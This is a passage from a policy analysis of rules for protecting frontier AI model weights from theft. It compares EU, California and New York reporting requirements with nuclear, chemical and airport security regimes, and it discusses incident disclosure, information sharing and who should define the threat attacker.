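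SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a company's best model and no death or injury resulted, the company would have no duty under that provision to report the theft.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

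| Text | Status at the end of 2026 | Who chooses the attacker | Is theft of weights reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is optional | The developer, within limits | Yes, within five days under the Code |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | Only if it causes death or injury |
| White House accord | Signed; not binding | The developer | No legal duty |

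Little enforcement so far has concerned the protection of weights. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about loss of control. The bluntest government action of the year, the export controls on two Anthropic models, used a law that wasn't written for AI safety. Governments may act even without a specific rule, but developers then can't know in advance what will lead to action.

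### What a quiet record can mean

Public records of attacks are incomplete in every sector, especially where attacks can easily go unnoticed. Ylönen and colleagues cite a review of 369 physical and digital security incidents in the process industry. They report that incidents became much more frequent after 2000. About 27% of those in the last 20 years had digital causes, and their number stayed almost level apart from a peak between 2000 and 2004.

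Even if all 369 had happened within those 20 years, they would average only 18 a year, in an industry with more than 12,000 major sites in the EU alone. Attacks may be that rare, or most may never get into a database. Neighbours notice a fire, but nobody outside the company sees an intruder look around a control network and leave. The rise after 2000 could likewise reflect more attacks or more reporting, since companies and journalists started paying more attention to security at about that time.

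The record for AI is even shorter. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, and the public accounts of the 2026 break-ins include none. The defences may have held, or nobody capable may have tried. Somebody may also have taken a copy without the developer finding out, or the developer may know and have kept quiet, as OpenAI did after the 2023 intrusion.

Attackers sometimes stay away for reasons that have little to do with the defences. Lyman, citing the 9/11 Commission report, recounts that al-Qaeda's planners considered crashing an airliner into a nuclear plant near New York but gave up the idea, partly because they wrongly believed the airspace around it was protected. Anyone who judged the plant's security by the fact that it had not been attacked would have credited it with a defence it did not have.

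The theft of model weights is also unusually easy to miss. A nuclear plant can discover missing fuel by counting it, and a chemical company can discover missing chemicals by weighing a tank. But copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer has to detect the copying itself, in logs that a skilled intruder may have altered.

How much a quiet record should reassure anyone depends on how many thefts would become public. The next table uses invented figures for five developers over three years, which makes 15 chances for a theft to happen. It gives the probability that the public hears of no theft at all:

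| Share of thefts that become public | If each developer has a 10% chance of a theft each year | If the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 74% | 97% |
| Nine in ten | 24% | 87% |

In the first row, three years without news of a theft are almost as likely when theft is a serious danger as when it is rare, so they should hardly change anyone's opinion. In the second row, they are 3.6 times as likely if theft is rare, which makes them some evidence that it is. Better disclosure would therefore make the absence of bad news more informative.

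A reporting law moves a sector only part of the way from the first row to the second, because companies can't report what they haven't detected. California's law requires little reporting even of detected thefts, unless someone gets hurt. The EU's five-day rule requires more, but the reports go to officials, not the public. Officials would then know much better than anyone else what three years without a publicly reported incident mean, roughly as governments do in the nuclear sector.

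### What sharing adds

Companies can learn more about attackers by sharing what each of them sees. Suppose an attacker tries the same trick on ten companies in turn, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it. If every company that notices warns the others in time, the tenth has an 87% chance of being warned before the attacker reaches it (1 − 0.8⁹). With five companies, the last has a 59% chance of being warned. Frontier AI has few leading developers, so they have less to gain from sharing only among themselves than airlines or chemical companies do. They would gain more by including cloud providers and other companies that the same attackers target.

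In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. A member that reports an attack also reveals something about its own defences to its competitors.

In the United States, companies that share such information rely partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives them privacy and liability protections when they pass threat details to each other or to the government. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. The latest extension is part of a stopgap funding law that runs until 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution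 Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Senator Paul, who also stood in the way of CFATS, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

Industry groups told House leaders in July that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse where companies and agencies work together to find and repair software weaknesses. Advances in AI are one of the main reasons this work needs to be fast. The groups had an obvious interest in the extension, but the problem they describe is real. A company's lawyers may well stop it from sharing when they don't know whether the protection will exist next month, and a warning delayed by legal review is of little use to the next target.

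Governments provide information that companies can't get from each other, such as intercepted messages, the watchlist, or knowledge of how a foreign agency works. For example, the September advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns gave developers signs to look for in their own traffic. CISA has given chemical companies classified and unclassified briefings every quarter.

Such help depends heavily on the people who give it. By GAO's count, CISA had 214 staff working on chemical security in the 2024 fiscal year and 52 a year later. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One said that before the cuts, its contact had brought together police, firefighters, a railway company and social services after an illegal campfire spread to the fence of a chemical site. Companies also said they had been able to discuss weaknesses frankly with their contacts without fearing a penalty,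 even though the agency had the power to penalise them. They evidently trusted particular people, and a new official in the same job would have to earn that trust again.

Briefings also go out of date. CISA's last documented assessment of risks to the chemical sector dates from 2015. The agency finished a new draft in February 2025, but the draft is on hold while the administration reviews the policy behind it. A chemical company that relied on the 2015 assessment would be planning for attackers as they were before Triton.

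### Whether it helps when the state names the attacker

The strongest evidence for having the state specify which attacker operators must defend against comes from mock attacks on US nuclear plants. The failure rate fell from 47% to between 5% and 10%, even though the NRC had meanwhile increased the assumed number of attackers.

But the plants that failed in the 1990s also had a government-defined attacker to defend against, because the design basis threat had been in the rules since 1979, so defining the attacker can't by itself explain the difference. After 2001 the NRC also raised its standards for training guards and tested plants every three years instead of every eight, and a law made the tests hard to cancel. The exercises changed too, so the two failure rates aren't strictly comparable, and both figures come from Lyman, who wants to keep the tests. Even so, changes in scoring alone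 are unlikely to explain a drop of that size, and frequent, compulsory tests by someone other than the plant seem the most plausible cause.

CFATS supports the same conclusion. It ranked sites by their chemicals, and its inspectors still found alarms that nobody watched. An unwatched alarm is a fault whoever the intruder is, so inspectors could find it by visiting the site, without a theory of who might attack. At American airports, by contrast, the government named the banned objects and did the screening itself, and undercover testers still got through 67 times. The testers could count these failures because everyone had agreed beforehand what the checkpoint should stop.

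Naming an attacker therefore seems to help mainly because it makes a test possible. If a developer in the EU names criminal groups in its security goal, the Commission can test the developer's security against them. If the developer names only opportunists, it can meet its goal cheaply and the test will be easy. The developer has a motive to aim low because it pays for the protection, and an excuse because it can't see most of the threat. A state has better information about the threat and doesn't pay for the protection.

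One argument against leaving the state to define the threat is that regulations can be slow to change. The NRC ordered plants to strengthen their defences soon after the 2001 attacks, but did not revise the design basis threat in its regulations until 2007. In AI, a description of attackers written in 2020 would have left out agents that can search a company's entire code, as Hacktron's did in July. A state that defined the threat in a regulation would need a quicker way to update it, such as the orders governments give airlines.

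The state's choice is also open to pressure. According to Lyman, nuclear companies fought the cost of the stronger requirements and have spent the last decade getting some of them reversed. Because the details are restricted, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change in the assumed attacker reflects new intelligence or successful lobbying. The results of mock attacks give them a rough check, since an assumed attacker that every plant always defeats is probably too weak. The NRC plans to stop assigning results in a form that makes this check easy.
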